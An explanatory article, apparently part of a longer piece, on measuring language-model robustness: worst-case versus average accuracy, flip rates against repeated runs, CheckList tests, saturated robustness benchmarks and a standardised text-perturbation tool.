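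Worst-case accuracy also differs from the score on the worst edit. B has ten failures across nine edits. If they are spread as evenly as possible, one edit causes two failures and the others cause one each, so B still scores 80% on its worst edit. Its worst-case accuracy is 0% because the edit that causes a failure can differ from question to question.

Memorising the original questions can inflate a model's relative drop in score, as in the maths tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models scored lower on paraphrased test questions than on the originals. Average accuracy across all the models was 0.54 on both the first and the last set of paraphrases, so the drop appeared only in comparison with the originals.

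### Which score suits which use

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue that the purpose of a test should determine which score is used. A company that puts every customer's text into one fixed instruction can pick the instruction that works best, so it needs the model's highest score. It should check that score on new questions, because the chosen instruction may have done best on the old ones by chance. The developer of a general model can't choose its users' words, so it needs the average score across differently worded instructions.

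The two scores can differ enormously. On a task of finding rhymes, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction and averaged only 0.17 over all of them. For a product that handles many tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

For Falcon, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

| What someone wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
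| How often will a user who asks once get a right answer? | Average accuracy after editing |
| How much of the ordinary test score does an edit remove? | Relative drop |
| Will two people who describe the same case get the same answer? | Flip rate, compared with repeated runs of one prompt |
| On how many questions does no tested wording cause an error? | Worst-case accuracy |
| How well can a company do with one carefully chosen instruction? | Score of the best instruction, on new questions |

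How well an average robustness score reflects real use depends on the mix of edits in the test. If the test gives typos and paraphrases equal weight but users make typos far more often, the average won't match what users experience.

Some researchers also report best-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as an estimate of what a model knows but can't reliably retrieve. Guessing can also raise it. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten wordings.

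To try to recover this hidden knowledge, they had seven models reword factual questions before answering them, and six gave more right answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often.

### The more wordings, the lower the worst case

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as testers add versions of each text. If a model has an independent 98% chance of answering each version correctly, its worst-case accuracy is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, over ten versions and 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, over fifty. Worst-case scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of versions and similar edits.

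Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, made an early case for judging models by their worst results. They took open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots, had GPT-4 reword each one ten times, and corrected the rewordings by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answer with its own answer and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better, so a score of 50 means it judged the two equally good.

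Llama 2 70B scored 32.2 on the original requests. For each number of wordings, the table gives the model's worst and best scores, averaged over every possible selection of that many wordings from the eleven.

| Number of wordings | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues considered ten rewordings sufficient because the scores were levelling off. The eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by more than half a point, so further rewordings could bring it below 9.4.

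The researchers' main argument for the worst score is that users can't avoid bad wordings. A wording that was worst for one model was seldom worst for the others. When they showed a model two wordings and asked which would lead it to give the better answer, ChatGPT and the three Llama models were right 50% to 53% of the time.

One remedy was to combine a model's predictions across all eleven wordings, which raised Llama 2 70B's worst score from 9.4 to 31.4. That gain is largely automatic, because every wording then leads to the same answer, so the worst, average and best scores are identical. It is fairer to compare 31.4 with the old average of 29.2. For Llama 2 13B, the same method lowered the average from 24.0 to 17.3.

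Invalid edits distort a worst-case score more than an average. If each of ten edits to a question has an independent 4% chance of being invalid, about 34% of questions will have at least one invalid edit. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 10% to 16% of their automatic paraphrases were wrong, but removing them hardly changed how models ranked by average or best score. They did not test a worst-case ranking.

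Later studies found higher worst-case scores on easier tasks. Faghih and colleagues tested thirteen models on GSM8K maths problems and reworded versions of them. One of the models, GPT-4.1, scored 94.0% on the original problems and averaged 89.7% over all wordings. Its results differed between wordings for 15% of the problems, so its worst-case accuracy was at most 85%.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 24 versions of each question, varying the wording, the worked examples and the randomness in the model's choice of words. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy was 95% to 97%, and the models gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. By the formula above, an average of 96% over 24 versions would allow a worst-case accuracy as low as 4%. Most failures must have been on the same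 few reviews, so these models are much more like A than B.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, and that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring robustness. Across their experiments, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. But accuracy was a poor guide to consistency for two sizes of gpt-oss on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Their accuracy differed by one point, yet the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

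### Flip rates and repeated runs

A model can change its answer when nobody has edited the question. If it has an independent 90% chance of being right on every question, two runs of the same prompt disagree about correctness with a probability of

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

When a model with 90% accuracy answers the same questions in two independent runs, up to 18% of its answers can be expected to change between right and wrong. If it always gets the same 90% of questions right, none will. A flip rate of 18% after an edit could therefore mean that the edit had no effect or that it caused every change. Running the original prompt again, as researchers did in the study of edited patient messages, would distinguish the two.

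Developers often try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models at this setting ten times on each of eight tasks. On 100 college maths questions, GPT-4o had a median score of 69%. It answered 88% of the questions correctly at least once, but only 44% correctly all ten times.

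So a test with ten harmless edits could have given GPT-4o a worst-case accuracy of 44% on these questions. For 99.6% of the logic puzzles in another set, it was right every time, so a baseline from one task can't be used for another. Atil and colleagues suspect that much of the variation arises because the services hosting the models process many users' requests together. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without such optimisations, its answers were identical every time.

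*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the variation from rewording prompts with the variation from rerunning them unchanged. Three models had to call the right software function with the right details in 150 tasks. The researchers ran the original prompts ten times at temperature zero, then ran four versions with small changes, such as fewer spaces or an added reminder to use the tools. They report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning.

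Those ratios are misleading because they compare the variation in individual results with the variation in the average over 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller. The table converts the paper's statistics into a common unit, the share of tasks on which one of two runs succeeds and the other fails.

| Model | Same prompt twice | Two different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% |
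| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

Rewording clearly affected the small Llama and roughly tripled the disagreement for Gemini. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it changed no more results than running the same prompt again (first column), so its 1.0% is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

Repeated runs are also useful for ordinary comparisons between models. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), when two models answer the same questions, the variation between runs is typically greater than the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging several runs per question reduces the variation between runs.

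A flip rate also depends on what counts as a different answer. Faghih and colleagues sorted answers to factual questions into right, wrong and not attempted, and compared the result for each original question with the most common result across its wordings. For Qwen3 1.7B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, these results differed on 21.8% of the questions. But the model was right on 1.1% of the questions by the original wording and 0.6% by the most common result, so at most 1.7% could have switched to or from a right answer. In nearly all the other cases, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer. These switches can matter to users, but they don't change the model's accuracy.

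Another choice is whether to compare every edit with the original or every version with every other. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer:

agreement = Σ n × (n − 1) / (V × (V − 1))

Here V is the number of versions, n is the number that received a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. If Model B gives one answer nine times and another once, its agreement is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9), or 80%. Two versions picked at random therefore disagree 20% of the time, nearly twice the model's flip rate of 11% against the original.

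Like certified scores, agreement and flip rates mean little without ordinary accuracy. A low flip rate also isn't always good, because a model should keep its answer after a negligible edit but usually change it after one that substantially disrupts the reasoning. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore measures flip rates separately for edits of different strengths.

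### CheckList tests one ability at a time

Each of these scores summarises a whole test, so it doesn't show which skill a model lacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. Testers list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test checks a basic ability with simple examples whose right answers are known. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. The researchers applied all three to RoBERTa and to commercial programs that judge whether a text is favourable. The table shows one test of each type and how often each system failed it.

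| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ability: "The food is not poor" is favourable or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Invariance: changing a place name in a tweet, such as Cuba to Canada, makes no difference | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Direction: adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more favourable | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

RoBERTa did best on negation but failed the directional test far more often than Microsoft's system did. No single ranking describes both results.

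Invariance and directional tests need no reference answers, because they only compare a model's outputs before and after an edit. Testers can run them on thousands of real, unlabelled tweets. But a program that called every text neutral would pass both tests in the table. It would fail basic tests, such as recognising that "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is favourable, so CheckList needs all three types.

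The method also exposed weaknesses in a BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above the human score. Given "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and asked "Who is a writer?", the model answered Aaron. It failed 67.5% of cases like this. Typos in real SQuAD questions changed its answer in 11.6% of cases.

CheckList is better at finding flaws than at measuring how common they are, and its failure rates don't estimate how often a model goes wrong in normal use. A tester writes a template such as "I didn't love the food" and a program swaps in other verbs and nouns, so one flaw can produce hundreds of nearly identical failures. In a two-hour trial with 18 language-processing practitioners, those who had the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

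### Tests that no longer separate models

A robustness test stops being useful when nearly every good model passes it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) looked for such tests in 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. They extracted 101 train-test splits, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset, and tested 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on them.

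In 14 of the splits, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test questions and lost no more than three points on questions from a different source. One example is training on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, and testing on SNLI. The researchers advise against using these splits to study robustness. The edited film reviews in the IMDb contrast sets had also become easy. The best model scored 95.7% on them, while the 2020 model had scored 84.2%.

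Other old tests remained hard, including Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences. The table shows the highest F1 score on each of four edited versions of SQuAD, and how far that score was below the same model's ordinary score.

| Edit | Best score | Points below ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reworded with no attempt to mislead | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| Questions reworded to mislead | 85.9 | 8.1 |
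| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |

Reading systems look robust on the first test but not on the last. CheckList results differed even more sharply from ordinary accuracy. All the models scored above 89% at recognising when two questions have the same meaning, but their accuracy on CheckList's tests of that task was as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, though not on every test, and the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On contrast sets, the newer Flan-T5 11B was much more consistent than the 2020 models on some datasets, but not on BoolQ or DROP.

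Gupta and colleagues also changed how they counted successful attacks by programs like TextFooler. The usual attack success rate is the share of correctly answered examples for which the program finds an edit that changes the model's prediction. Under the new rule, the edit must also leave the right answer unchanged, according to GPT-4, and go undetected by a classifier trained to recognise edited text. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MultiNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.

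Part of that fall comes from removing invalid edits, which made up about 40% of the total for three of the five attack programs, although GPT-4's judgments of validity were wrong an estimated 10% to 20% of the time. Much of the rest comes from the detector, which the researchers had trained on TextFooler's own edits, so the fall doesn't mean that GPT-2 XL itself was robust. The new rate measures the model and the detector together, whereas the old rate measured only the model. Someone deploying the whole system needs the new rate, but it can't show whether the model itself has improved.

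### One name for different edits

Even studies that use the same score often apply different edits under the same name. In October 2026, IBM Research released *perturber*, a text-editing tool meant to solve this problem. Its developer argues that each research team writes its own editing programs, so results for "typos" in two papers may not describe the same change. For example, the typos in *Brittlebench* and in the study by Zhu and colleagues differed in number and in whether they could change a figure in a maths problem.

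The tool offers 68 named edits, each with fixed code and adjustable settings. For edits that don't need a language model, the same text, settings and random seed (the number that sets the program's random choices) always produce the same result. The result also depends on the order of the edits. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld". Two teams that both report "capitals and merged words" could have tested different texts.

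Using the same code makes edits repeatable but not necessarily valid. In a test on only six original texts, a language model classified an average of 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as doing so. Some of its approvals are doubtful, including one for a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

The choice of score still matters when everyone uses the same edit. One of the tool's edits swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there". In early results on a multiple-choice science test, it changed about fifty of each model's answers but left each model's average accuracy almost the same, so the relative drop was close to zero.
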